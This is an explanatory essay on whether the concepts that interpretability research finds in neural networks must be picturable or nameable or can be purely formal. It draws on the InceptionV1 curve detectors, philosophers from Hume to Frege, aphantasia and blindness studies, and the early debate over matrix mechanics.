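# Must the concepts inside an AI system be picturable, or can they be purely formal?

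## What it means for a model's concept to be picturable, nameable or formal

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. Engineers design a training procedure, which sets the millions or billions of numbers (the weights) that a network's behaviour depends on. Interpretability is needed because a person who reads these weights learns almost nothing about what the network will do. Mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field most relevant here, studies the parts and steps inside a trained network that produce its behaviour.

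Interpretability researchers mostly report the concepts they find in a network as images, sets of typical examples, or words such as "dog" or "refusal". But some of what networks learn can be stated exactly only in mathematics, and people disagree about whether such a statement is enough to make a concept interpretable. Some hold that a concept is interpretable only if a person can picture or name it. Others accept a purely formal description, which specifies mathematically what the concept does without using an image or an everyday word. Still others require that a person could learn the concept, even if no one has yet.

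### Layers, activations and features

Deep networks consist of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. An input layer takes in the data, hidden layers process it, and an output layer delivers the prediction (Beisbart and Räz 2022, *Philosophy of science at sea*). Each neuron typically takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before it and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces every negative result with zero. An activation is the list of numbers that the network produces at one layer for one input. For a layer of 500 neurons, one can treat this list as a point in a space of 500 dimensions.

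Some neurons stand for one thing, but many don't. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of cats and also to pictures of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more items of information in a layer than the layer has neurons. It can do this because a space of many dimensions has room for a very large number of almost perpendicular directions. Each item can have its own direction, meaning a fixed mixture of neurons, though the items interfere with each other somewhat. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks. A network made to represent five quantities in two dimensions kept only the two most important ones when all five were usually present, but began to store others as well once each was rare. Superposition is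 still a hypothesis for large language models, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one.

If the idea is right, an activation $h$ is approximately a sum, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where each $\phi_i$ is a direction and $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly that direction is present for a given input. A feature is such a direction, or some other pattern in the activations, that researchers treat as one unit of what the network represents. The definition includes other patterns because a single direction can't capture every feature. For example, Engels and colleagues had found by 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Papers also differ in what they call a feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of object: single neurons, directions, entries in a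 learned dictionary, and components of circuits (subnetworks that carry out a particular computation).

### How researchers find candidate concepts

A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains on a network's activations. The researcher labels a set of inputs by whether each has some property, such as a sentence having a plural subject, then runs them through the network and records the activations $h$ at one layer. The researcher then fits a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high for inputs with the property and low for the rest. If the probe also does well on new inputs, the layer carries the information and $w$ is a candidate feature. Showing that the network uses the information requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes as expected. A more important limit for the present question is that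 someone must be able to label the examples beforehand, so a probe can only detect concepts that people can already apply.

Sparse autoencoders need no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

where the $d_i$ are a learned dictionary of directions, usually several times more numerous than the neurons, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of each direction for that input. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the total of the strengths. The penalty pushes most of them to zero, so that each activation becomes a sum of a few dictionary entries. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of an image classifier from 2014, using 5 billion activations and, in the deepest layers she studied, a dictionary eight times the size of the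 original.

The output is a list of numbered directions without names. A person or an automatic labelling program then has to work out what each direction represents, usually from the inputs that activate it most strongly. Barez and colleagues warn that many features found this way may be illusory or have no causal role in the network.

### One feature, given in four ways

InceptionV1, the classifier that Gorton studied, contains the best-documented feature in the field. Ten neurons in its layer 3b respond to curves, each preferring a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months studying these neurons, mostly neuron 379, for *Curve Detectors* (2020). They chose curves partly because artificial ones are easy to draw. Their work and later research make it possible to compare the ways one person can convey the same concept to another.

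A concept is picturable if one can present it as an image, a mental image or a set of typical examples. Feature visualisation computes an input image that makes a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. For one curve-detecting neuron, it produced images of curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded the procedure for variety. Photographs are harder to interpret. Many of those that excite the neuron most show clocks, so someone who saw only those might conclude that it detects clocks. The researchers therefore also sampled images from the whole range of responses. Good curves at the right angle produced the strongest responses, and flat or tilted ones produced weaker responses. Images with responses around zero were mostly straight lines or had no arcs, and those with negative responses showed curves turned by more than 45 degrees.

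A concept is nameable if people can state it in words they already have. "Curve" is the obvious word for this one. To test how well it fits, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without looking at the neuron's responses, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. His labels matched the responses well. When the researchers weighted each level of response by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent, and they attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. That is decent evidence for the word, though not a perfect fit. "Curve" also applies just as well to the other nine neurons, so it needs an angle to single out this one. In the next layer, the choice of word becomes a judgement call. Neuron 406 in layer 4a looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with some odd side responses,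 but the photographs that activate it most are of cups and pans viewed from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues decided that "tilted 3d circle" was the better description.

People also learn concepts by practice, sometimes without a word or a picture that sums them up. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a test. It defines a machine concept as any property whose value for an input depends on some function of the machine, such as "neuron 1383 fires". A person understands the concept to the extent that they can predict that value for new cases. For neuron 379, a learner would see image crops with the neuron's response to each, take quizzes, and then take a final exam on crops they had not seen. Cammarata's blind sorting was close to taking that exam without the training, and his mistakes suggest what the training would have to cover.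 After hundreds of curves he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. When the researchers traced which earlier neurons had driven the response, they found subtle curves that he had missed.

The neuron's response can also be described by a formula. It is a roughly Gaussian function of the drawn curve's orientation $\theta$, centred on the preferred angle. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, have since described the whole family of curve neurons. Their method resembles a sparse autoencoder except that its units are small groups of directions. Applied to InceptionV1, it recovered a single closed loop in activation space, and the position along the loop encodes $\theta$. They argue that all the curve neurons read from this loop. They then split the loop into Fourier components, parts that go round once, twice or three times while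 the drawn curve turns through a full circle. The first three components carried 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance.

A reader can work out the consequences with school trigonometry. Suppose each component traces a circle, in a plane perpendicular to the others. Then a neuron that reads along the direction for angle $\theta_0$ responds in proportion to

$$0.59\cos\delta + 0.18\cos 2\delta + 0.12\cos 3\delta, \qquad \delta = \theta - \theta_0 .$$

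This comes to 0.89 at the preferred angle, about 0.33 for a curve 45 degrees off, close to zero at 67 degrees, and −0.53 for a curve facing the opposite way. The ReLU removes the negative values, leaving a single bump. The same expression describes every detector in the family, including those for angles at which the network has no dedicated neuron. Gorton had found sparse-autoencoder features for several of those angles. Fel and colleagues regard the splitting of the loop into many separate features as an artefact of the sparse autoencoder, and on their evidence that seems right. They caution that enough Fourier components can describe anything, so the result needs to be compared with a random baseline.

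The formula also describes properties that the picture and the word do not. The component that completes three cycles as a curve makes one full turn has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 120 degrees. No everyday word covers this property, and examples of it would look unrelated. But $\theta$ is the orientation of a curve only because somebody drew curves and measured the responses, so the equation still relies on grounding, which is whatever connects an internal state to the things in the world it is about.

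A working copy is a stricter kind of formal description. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm they had found in InceptionV1. The small network's curve neurons approximated InceptionV1's over a range of angles and radii. The fit is approximate in every case, though. The 2020 study had found that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve can move a neuron's response by several standard deviations. Someone who had only the word "curve", the picture or the smooth sum of cosines would not expect that sensitivity.

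### Content and intelligibility

People who argue about whether a concept is interpretable often conflate two questions. The first is whether an internal state has content for the model, meaning it carries some definite information that the network reuses across inputs. The second is whether people can understand that content.

To test what a state in the network represents, researchers strengthen or suppress it and check whether behaviour changes as it should if the state has the claimed content. This test can succeed even if nobody finds the content easy to grasp, so evidence that the content is intelligible has to come from people. Beisbart and Räz report a useful criterion from the philosopher of science Henk de Regt, who holds that understanding includes the ability to anticipate what follows from a theory without working through the full derivation. A concept is intelligible in this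 sense when a person can foresee its typical consequences without doing the whole calculation.

A network may rely on a state for which nobody has a word or a useful picture. A dictionary entry can also acquire a clear, memorable label even though the network's later layers don't use it. Some formal descriptions are easier to understand than others. The full list of InceptionV1's weights formally describes the curve detectors, but a human reader can't understand them from it. The sum of three cosines is equally formal, and anyone comfortable with trigonometry can see from it that the response falls away on both sides of the preferred angle.

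The requirement that concepts be picturable or nameable answers the question about intelligibility, as does the less demanding requirement that they be learnable. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states the view that concepts are learnable: humans do not yet understand all the concepts of AI systems, but could understand them given the right explanation. This view assumes that a concept is already in the network before any person has it.

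The formal position is first a claim about content. It holds that mathematics can fully specify which information a state carries and what the state does, without an image. Someone can accept this about the curve loop and still want pictures before calling the loop interpretable. They disagree with supporters of the formal position only when those supporters add that the formula is a sufficient explanation, which is also a claim about how intelligible an explanation must be.

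### Whether the definition should mention people

How researchers define a concept partly settles this dispute. Barez and colleagues define it as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" identifiable across different instances or contexts. A dog and the colour red qualify, and so does a unit of information with no natural human description, as long as it is coherent and the network reuses it. It may take context to tell whether a concept is present, since the word "bank" can mean a river bank or a financial institution, but once identified it is the same concept wherever it occurs. They conclude that some concepts are interpretable to humans but that a concept doesn't have to be. They also say that concepts that matter to a model's computation without matching human categories are underexplored.

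Other definitions include human understanding. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) calls a feature "a human-interpretable input property that is encoded in LM activations". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the field as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that humans can understand. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) defines interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in terms understandable to a human. Its standard is loose enough to include the source code of Linux, even though a developer might find that code overwhelming.

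A definition of interpretability can reasonably mention people, since explanations are for someone. But if a feature has to be human-interpretable by definition, then "every feature is interpretable" is true whatever researchers find, and a pattern that the network depends on but nobody understands doesn't count as a feature. Definitions that leave people out avoid this problem but have others. Elhage and colleagues admitted that they weren't confident in any definition, but wrote with the idea that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron. This defines the term by reference to a network that may not exist. The Alignment Forum post *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* considers the common answer that features are the basic operations of the algorithm a network implements, and objects that there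 may be no unique clean algorithm, or none that people could find and understand.

Even the 2026 survey is inconsistent on this point. In the section after their definition of a concept, Barez and colleagues use "feature" for any model representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, which, read literally, would leave machine-specific concepts without features. But their formal definition in the same section requires only a geometric structure in the activations that predicts the presence or expression of the concept and is causally relevant to it. The formal definition fits their account of concepts and is the better one to keep. It also lets us ask why people can understand some directions in a network's activation space and not others, a question that *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) left open.

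## The older dispute over whether thought needs images

Philosophers have long argued about whether people can think without images. Aristotle claimed in *De Anima* that they can't. Some later writers believed that images give a word its content, while others believed only that images help a person grasp content the word already has. Refuting the first view leaves open how far the second is true.

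### What images were meant to supply

David Hume gave a simple version of the first view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He divided the contents of the mind into impressions, which are sensations and feelings as they occur, and ideas, which he thought were fainter copies of impressions. A complex idea need not copy anything. Hume could imagine a city with golden pavements and ruby walls although he had never seen one. But the simple parts of such an idea must come from experience. He challenged doubters to produce a simple idea with no matching impression, and he pointed out that people who lack a sense from birth also lack the ideas that belong to it. In his *Enquiry* (1748) he used this principle to test suspicious philosophical terms by asking which impression the supposed idea came from. If there was none, the term probably had no meaning.

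Hume admitted that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one would notice the gap if the others were arranged from dark to light, and could supply the missing shade. He considered this exception too unusual to matter, but it is awkward for him because the new idea gets its content from its place in an ordered series. He also conceded that people have no adequate idea of a large number such as a thousand, only the power to produce such an idea using the decimal system. So even in the *Treatise*, a rule for using signs performs some of the functions that Hume assigned to images.

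Immanuel Kant wrote in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), "Thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind." He meant that a concept tells us about the world only if it can apply to something given in experience. People often cite the line to show that Kant also thought concepts need images, but by "intuition" (*Anschauung* in German) he meant a direct relation to a single object rather than a picture. Human beings have such a relation only through the senses.

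Kant denied that an image alone could connect a concept to the objects it applies to. Any image of a triangle has particular angles, whereas the concept covers every triangle. Five dots in a row are an image of the number five, but thinking of number in general is closer to having a method for producing such images. Kant called such a method a schema. In the vocabulary of interpretability, he was asking for concepts to be grounded, and he thought a rule could ground them.

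### Thinking with signs

René Descartes gave the standard example of understanding without picturing. In the sixth of his *Meditations* (1641), he compared a triangle with a chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides. He understood both equally well but could picture only the triangle. When he tried to imagine the chiliagon, he got a confused many-sided shape that could just as well have represented a figure with ten thousand sides. So he couldn't have been relying on the picture when he reasoned about the chiliagon.

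School geometry supports his point. The interior angles of a figure with $n$ sides add up to $(n-2) \times 180$ degrees, so each angle of a regular chiliagon is 179.64 degrees, and each angle of a regular figure with ten thousand sides is 179.964 degrees. Nobody could see that difference of about a third of a degree in a mental image, but it follows from the formula.

Pierre Gassendi, one of Descartes' critics, objected that Descartes understood only the word "chiliagon", not the thousand-sided figure it names. Descartes answered that people can prove many things about the figure, which they couldn't do if they knew only its name. That is a good answer to Gassendi, but it doesn't explain what goes on in people's minds when they prove things about the figure without attending to any of its sides.

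Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz offered an explanation in *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth, and Ideas* (1684), using the same figure. When he thought about a chiliagon, a polygon with a thousand equal sides, he didn't stop to consider what a side is, what equality is, or what a thousand is. He let the words stand in for the ideas, remembering that he knew what they meant and could explain them later. He called this "blind" or "symbolic" thinking, and found it in algebra, arithmetic and almost everywhere else.

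Leibniz also saw how reasoning with signs can go wrong. The phrase "the fastest possible motion" seems clear but describes something impossible. If a wheel turned at that speed, the end of a spoke extended beyond the rim would move faster than the rim. People who reason with signs may not notice the contradiction, because each word makes sense separately. Leibniz concluded that to have an idea of a thing, one must both understand its definition and know that the thing is possible, either by analysing the definition until any contradiction would show or by finding an actual instance. Anyone who accepts purely formal concepts needs some check of this kind.

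Leibniz's thinker can in principle exchange the signs for ideas, but George Berkeley argued that some useful signs stand for no idea. In the seventh dialogue of *Alciphron* (1732), the freethinker Alciphron says that the religious word "grace" is empty because he finds no idea attached to it. His opponent Euphranor compares words to the counters in a card game. Players don't need to picture a sum of money each time they move a counter, as long as they agreed on its value at the start and can settle up at the end. Euphranor then asks Alciphron what idea he has of force, apart from moving bodies and the effects of force on them. Alciphron can't give one, though he accepts that physicists have proved useful theorems about force.

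Berkeley's other example was the square root of a negative number. Rafael Bombelli had shown how useful such roots were in 1572, with the equation $x^3 = 15x + 4$. The standard formula for equations of this type gives

$$x = \sqrt[3]{2 + 11\sqrt{-1}} + \sqrt[3]{2 - 11\sqrt{-1}} .$$

Multiplying out shows that the first cube root is $2 + \sqrt{-1}$ and the second is $2 - \sqrt{-1}$. The impossible-looking $\sqrt{-1}$ terms cancel, which leaves $x = 4$, and this is correct because $64 = 60 + 4$. More than two centuries passed before Caspar Wessel and Jean-Robert Argand drew such numbers as points on a plane. Their picture made the numbers much easier to work with, but mathematicians had been getting correct answers without it.

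But Berkeley's standard for meaning is lenient. He wanted to defend religious language, and he held that words can be meaningful by guiding actions and feelings, even if they bring no idea to mind. His argument shows that a sign can be meaningful without an image. However, a word could meet his standard without describing anything real, so the argument doesn't settle whether the sign refers to anything in the world.

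In sections 58 to 60 of *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), Gottlob Frege argued that a word can have a meaning even if we can't picture what it stands for. He was answering the objection that number words can't stand for objects because we can't picture a number as an object. Frege replied that we can't picture our distance from the Sun either, yet we still trust the calculation and draw conclusions from it. When we think of the Earth, we may imagine a ball of moderate size, though we know the Earth is nothing like that. He granted that people may be unable to think without some images, but held that the connection between those images and the content of the thought can be entirely arbitrary. To find out what a word means, he said, we should look at the complete sentences in which it occurs and ask what those sentences contribute to our reasoning.

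If Frege is right, finding that everyone has images while thinking wouldn't show that the images supply meaning. Finding even a few people who understand ordinary words without any imagery would count for more, because it would refute Aristotle's claim. Frege's examples don't remove Kant's requirement, though. The distance to the Sun is more than a figure in a calculation because astronomers have measured angles and times.

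### People who report no images

The first laboratory evidence came from Würzburg, where Oswald Külpe led a group of psychologists. In 1901 Karl Marbe asked people to do simple tasks, such as comparing two weights, and then describe what had gone through their minds. They could describe sensations and images around the moment of judgement, but not the judgement itself. In 1907 Karl Bühler put difficult questions and aphorisms to trained participants, including Külpe. They answered yes or no, then reported how they had reached the answer. They often said that they had known what they meant without any image or inner speech.

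Edward Titchener, who ran the laboratory at Cornell, disagreed. In lectures published in 1909, he described his own thinking as full of images. He pictured "cow" as a longish rectangle with a kind of pout, and "meaning" as the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into something dark and soft. He argued that the Würzburg participants had described what their thoughts were about instead of the experience itself. Better observers, he said, would find faint images and bodily sensations, and observers at Cornell later did.

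Neither laboratory could check its reports against anything else, and both relied on a few trained people who knew the theories. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how common imageless thought is. If anything, Titchener's scoop supports Frege, because the image was vivid but nobody could learn from it what "meaning" means.

Research on aphantasia, the absence or near-absence of voluntary mental imagery, provides better evidence. Francis Galton came across the condition in 1880, when he asked people to describe their mental picture of that morning's breakfast table and several scientists protested that they had none. Psychologists now use a questionnaire in which people rate their image of each of 16 scenes from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as seeing). Zeman (2024), in *Aphantasia and hyperphantasia*, reports that about 1 per cent of people get the lowest possible total,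 16 out of 80. About another 1 to 5 per cent have at best vague and dim imagery.

These are still self-reports, but the results of several physical tests match them. When each eye sees a different picture, most people see the two alternately, and imagining one of them beforehand makes it more likely to appear first. This effect is almost absent in people with aphantasia. Frightening stories don't make them sweat as they do other people, although frightening photographs do. Their pupils react normally to real light but not to imagined light.

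Yet people with aphantasia do well on tasks that seem to need imagery. In one classic task, people decide whether two drawings show the same solid object from different angles, and they take longer the further the object has been turned. Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, describes an experiment in which people with aphantasia showed the same pattern of errors and response times as everyone else. In another experiment, participants saw a striped patch for a quarter of a second and had to report its angle nine seconds later. On half the trials, they also had to memorise a sequence of dots during the delay. The researchers had designed the task so that putting the angle into words wouldn't help, but they found no significant difference between people with aphantasia and controls. Zeman adds that people with aphantasia can correctly answer questions such as whether grass or a pine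 tree is the darker green, and that they are overrepresented in mathematical, computational and scientific occupations.

People with aphantasia may still think with some kind of imagery. Phillips argues that they lack object imagery, which shows what things look like, but often keep spatial imagery, which represents where things are and how they are arranged. The questionnaire measures vividness, so it misses spatial imagery. His account fits an experiment in which people with aphantasia drew fewer objects from memory than other people did, but placed them just as accurately. Other researchers favour explanations based on unconscious imagery or verbal strategies, and Phillips's explanation seems more plausible for the rotation task than for a question about shades of green.

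Even on his account, people don't need a conscious picture to understand what a pine tree is. Lacking one may have drawbacks, since people with aphantasia gave 30 per cent less information in a test of eyewitness memory. Phillips suspects that this is partly because they reported more cautiously, as they also invented fewer objects when they drew. None of the evidence is against printed pictures or sets of examples, which people with aphantasia can see.

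### What people born blind know about appearance

Hume's claim about missing senses can also be tested. John Locke, who had made a similar claim before him, thought that a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow but mistake the word for a description of their texture. The same person could learn the shape of a statue from a description, because touch gives experience of shape.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people of similar age and education. Participants read the names of 30 animals on cards, in Braille or in print, and sorted them into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people put both in the same pile. They then correlated the two groups' counts, with 1 meaning complete agreement. They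 also scored how easily sighted people could put each property into words, using an index that rises when speakers use fewer words and agree on them.

| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the blind and sighted groups | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Average sighted person's correlation with the sighted group | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Average blind person's correlation with the sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
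| Ease of putting the property into words | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, which sighted people described most easily, so they probably didn't learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Their mistakes suggest that they inferred each animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape, 65 per cent of sighted people chose the parrot, while 63 per cent of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, like most land mammals. The same reasoning led more than half of them to say, correctly, that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said skin because the scales are too fine to see easily.

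Kim and colleagues couldn't rule out Locke's explanation for the poor result on colour. But knowing which animals are grey is only one part of knowing about colour. Many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, according to a *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts. They also understand how colour works in different kinds of things. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) found that people born blind know that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why, according to a summary by the National Eye Institute (2021). Emma Barratt reported for the British Psychological Society that people born blind made much the same inferences as sighted people about the colours of objects that were new to both groups.

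More recently, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of inference directly in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. They asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and having many colours would help only one of them do its job. Both groups estimated more colours for that object, by the same margin. Their estimates also correlated almost equally with other people's ratings of how much colourfulness would help each object's function, at 0.82 for blind participants and 0.84 for sighted ones. A sighted participant explained that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant reasoned that such books are for children and that colours attract a child's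 attention.

Sighted and blind people agreed less on finer distinctions. The difference in colours within each pair correlated at 0.86 between two sighted samples, but at 0.51 between sighted and blind people. Blind people also don't always use the colour facts they know. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups.

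Whether this refutes Hume depends on what he meant by an idea of red. If he meant the experience of seeing red, people born blind lack it, and no sorting task could show otherwise. But his test of philosophical terms needs a stronger claim, that a word means nothing to someone who has never had the matching impression. The evidence is against that claim, because blind people use colour words to draw correct conclusions about things nobody has described to them. Still, they have other senses and talk with sighted people, so the experiments don't show that a concept could have content without contact with the world. A language model trained only on text would be a stricter test.

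### An atom without orbits

In the nineteenth century the physicist Lord Kelvin said that his test of whether we understand something in physics was whether we can make a mechanical model of it. Early atomic theory still more or less met this standard. In Niels Bohr's 1913 theory, electrons circled a nucleus in certain permitted orbits. But the theory gave the light an atom emits a different frequency from that of the electron's orbit, and nobody had observed an orbit.

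In July 1925 Werner Heisenberg proposed a theory that used only quantities physicists could measure, such as the frequencies and intensities of the emitted light. Each frequency belongs to a jump between two states of the atom, so it needs two labels, one for each state. Heisenberg therefore replaced the electron's position, which in the older theory was a single quantity changing over time, with a table of numbers $x_{nm}$, one for every pair of states $n$ and $m$. He then had to work out how to multiply two tables. Experiments had shown that the frequency for a jump from $n$ to $m$ equals the frequency for $n$ to $k$ plus the frequency for $k$ to $m$. To respect this, he added up the contributions of every intermediate state:

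$$(xy)_{nm} = \sum_k x_{nk}\, y_{km} .$$

With this rule, $xy$ and $yx$ can be different. That troubled Heisenberg, but his senior colleague Max Born recognised the tables as matrices, which mathematicians already knew how to multiply. Born then found that the matrices for momentum $p$ and position $q$ satisfy $pq - qp = h/2\pi i$, where $h$ is Planck's constant and $i$ is the square root of −1. Physicists could use matrix mechanics to calculate energy levels, including those of hydrogen, without saying where an electron was or how it moved.

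Erwin Schrödinger published an alternative to Heisenberg's theory in 1926. His wave mechanics describes an electron by a wave, and the energy levels of an atom correspond to standing waves, rather like the notes of a violin string. He showed that the two theories gave the same results. But he wrote that the difficult algebra of Heisenberg's theory and its lack of *Anschaulichkeit* (roughly, the quality of being visualisable) had put him off, even repelled him. His complaint rested on the view that people can think only in terms of space and time, and can't understand what doesn't fit into them.

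Many physicists preferred Schrödinger's version. In *Fresh Fields*, a chapter of his memoirs, Heisenberg recalled that Schrödinger's elegant treatment of hydrogen delighted everyone at a Munich lecture, including Heisenberg himself. But the picture had a serious defect, because nobody can visualize the wave for an atom with many electrons, even though Schrödinger's equation works for such atoms. The wave for one electron spreads through ordinary space, but the wave for two needs six dimensions, three for each, and the wave for the 26 electrons of an iron atom needs 78.

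Heisenberg replied in 1927, in the article that introduced the uncertainty principle. He put the word *anschaulich* in the title, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Uncertainty Principle* counts it among the German words with no unambiguous translation. The English version, *The Physical Content of Quantum Kinematics and Mechanics*, opens with two conditions for understanding the physical content of a theory. We must be able to see its qualitative experimental consequences in all simple cases, and we must have checked that applying it never leads to contradictions. Neither condition mentions a picture, and the second resembles the one Leibniz set for symbolic thinking.

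His example was Einstein's idea that space might be finite but have no edge. Nobody can picture this, because a picture would show the space from outside. But we can say that a traveller in it who kept going straight ahead would eventually return to the starting point.

Heisenberg then applied the same approach to the electron. He said that to talk about its position, one must describe an experiment that measures it, such as looking at the electron through a microscope. Light of wavelength $\lambda$ locates the electron to within about $\lambda$, but it also changes the electron's momentum by about $h/\lambda$, which makes the momentum uncertain by that amount. The product of the two uncertainties is about $h$ whatever the wavelength, so a sharper measurement of position leaves the momentum less certain.

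This argument uses pictures of a particle, a ray of light and a lens to show where the ordinary picture of a moving particle stops working, so Heisenberg hadn't given up visualisation entirely. But he had redefined it as being able to foresee experimental results. Schrödinger wanted to know what goes on inside an atom between measurements, and foreseeing results doesn't tell him that.

### De Regt and Dieks's criterion

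The philosophers of science De Regt and Dieks later turned Heisenberg's first condition into the criterion of intelligibility that Beisbart and Räz cite (*A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, 2005). By this criterion, a theory is intelligible to people who can foresee its consequences without doing the full calculation. De Regt and Dieks's standard example is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. Someone who knows the theory can see without calculating that heating a gas in a closed container makes the molecules move faster, so that they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. A calculation is needed only to work out how much it rises.

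Whether a theory is intelligible depends on the scientists' skills and background as well as on the theory, and can change over time. The criterion is only a sufficient condition, so a theory that fails it might be intelligible in some other way.

Pictures can help scientists meet this criterion, as they do with the gas. In *Space-time Visualisation and the Intelligibility of Physical Theories*, de Regt concluded from the quantum case that visualisation is an important tool but not a necessary one. In a later chapter, *Visualizability and Intelligibility*, he gave it more credit, calling it a tool that has proved very effective in science, and discussed the discovery of electron spin. In 1925 George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit explained some puzzling details of atomic spectra by supposing that the electron rotates like a small ball. This can't be literally true, because the ball's surface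 would have to move faster than light. But electrons do have the angular momentum and magnetism that the picture suggested, and Wolfgang Pauli, who distrusted such pictures, had not drawn that conclusion from his own more abstract description.

Showing that pictures are dispensable requires a theory that people can use in this qualitative way without them. Quantum mechanics provides some cases. Physicists can explain why atoms don't collapse by comparing how two energies change with the size of the atom. Confining an electron to a region of size $r$ takes energy in proportion to $1/r^2$, because of the uncertainty principle, while moving it closer to the nucleus releases energy in proportion to $1/r$. Halving $r$ quadruples the energy required but only doubles the energy released. Below a certain size, further shrinking takes more energy than it releases, so the atom can't collapse. Physicists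 can follow this explanation without picturing an orbit or doing an exact calculation.

A defender of images could fairly reply that people picture "a region of size $r$" too. Physicists understand quantum mechanics without a complete picture that is correct throughout, but they still use many partial pictures and know where each one fails. The history therefore does not show that pictures are dispensable. The criterion does not favour mathematics over pictures either. It would count a theory stated entirely in words as intelligible if people could foresee what followed from it.

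Another objection is that the criterion is too easy to satisfy. *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* points out that, by this standard, the task of understanding quantum mechanics seems already complete, whereas Richard Feynman remarked that nobody understands it. The two claims may concern different kinds of understanding. Feynman could predict the results of experiments as well as anyone, but he lacked an account of what the world is like if the theory is true. Physicists still disagree about that. The criterion describes command of a theory, which is worth having, but someone who wants to know what the theory implies about reality can reasonably ask for more.

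Older cases also show that whether a theory is intelligible and whether it is true need separate tests. Christiaan Huygens could follow Newton's derivations from universal gravitation but thought it absurd that bodies should attract each other across empty space. By de Regt and Dieks's criterion, the theory was intelligible to him, though he would have denied that it was. People can also foresee the consequences of a false theory. Anyone who thinks of heat as a fluid can see that it will flow from a hot body to a cold one until the two are level, although no such fluid exists.

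Schrödinger's complaint has some merit by this criterion. In 1926 few physicists had worked with matrices, and Pauli's derivation of the hydrogen spectrum from matrix mechanics was long and difficult. Most physicists couldn't see what the theory implied without calculating, so it wasn't yet intelligible to them. Training has changed that. Many students now first meet quantum mechanics through the spin of an electron, which they describe with two-by-two matrices. The product of the matrices for vertical and horizontal spin depends on the order of multiplication. If an electron's vertical spin is measured as "up" and its horizontal spin is then measured, a second vertical measurement will give "up" only half the time. A student who has practised with the matrices can see this without calculating.

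## The case for concepts a person can picture or name

People who want interpretable concepts to be picturable or nameable argue that an explanation is always for someone, so a concept that no person can grasp explains nothing, however exact its formula. They have in mind readers who can't spend years practising with a formalism, as physics students can with matrices. Such readers include a patient whose eye scan a network has graded and an engineer who must decide this week whether to release a model.

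### Why an explanation needs an audience

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes interpretation as translation between the network's space, whose axes are things like pixels and neurons, and a human space, whose axes are concepts people understand. The translation may miss some of what the network does, and it can't cover every concept people have. But on this view, a description that stays in the network's space still needs someone to interpret it.

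Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn this idea into a test. A user can reach an answer in human terms by running the model and translating its output, or by translating the input and working out the answer without the model. The model is interpretable to that user to the extent that both methods give the same answer. In their example, a model receives two numbers, which translate as "this is a one" and "this is red", and outputs a third, which translates as "this is even". Given a zero that isn't red, the user reasons that zero is even, and the model's translated output should give the same answer.

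Nobody could run this test on every input. Even an image of 100 black or white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, about $10^{30}$. If everything the answer depends on fits into ten yes-or-no concepts, only 1,024 cases remain. This is a good reason to explain a network with a few concepts instead of many pixels, although ten formal yes-or-no quantities would reduce the number of cases just as much.

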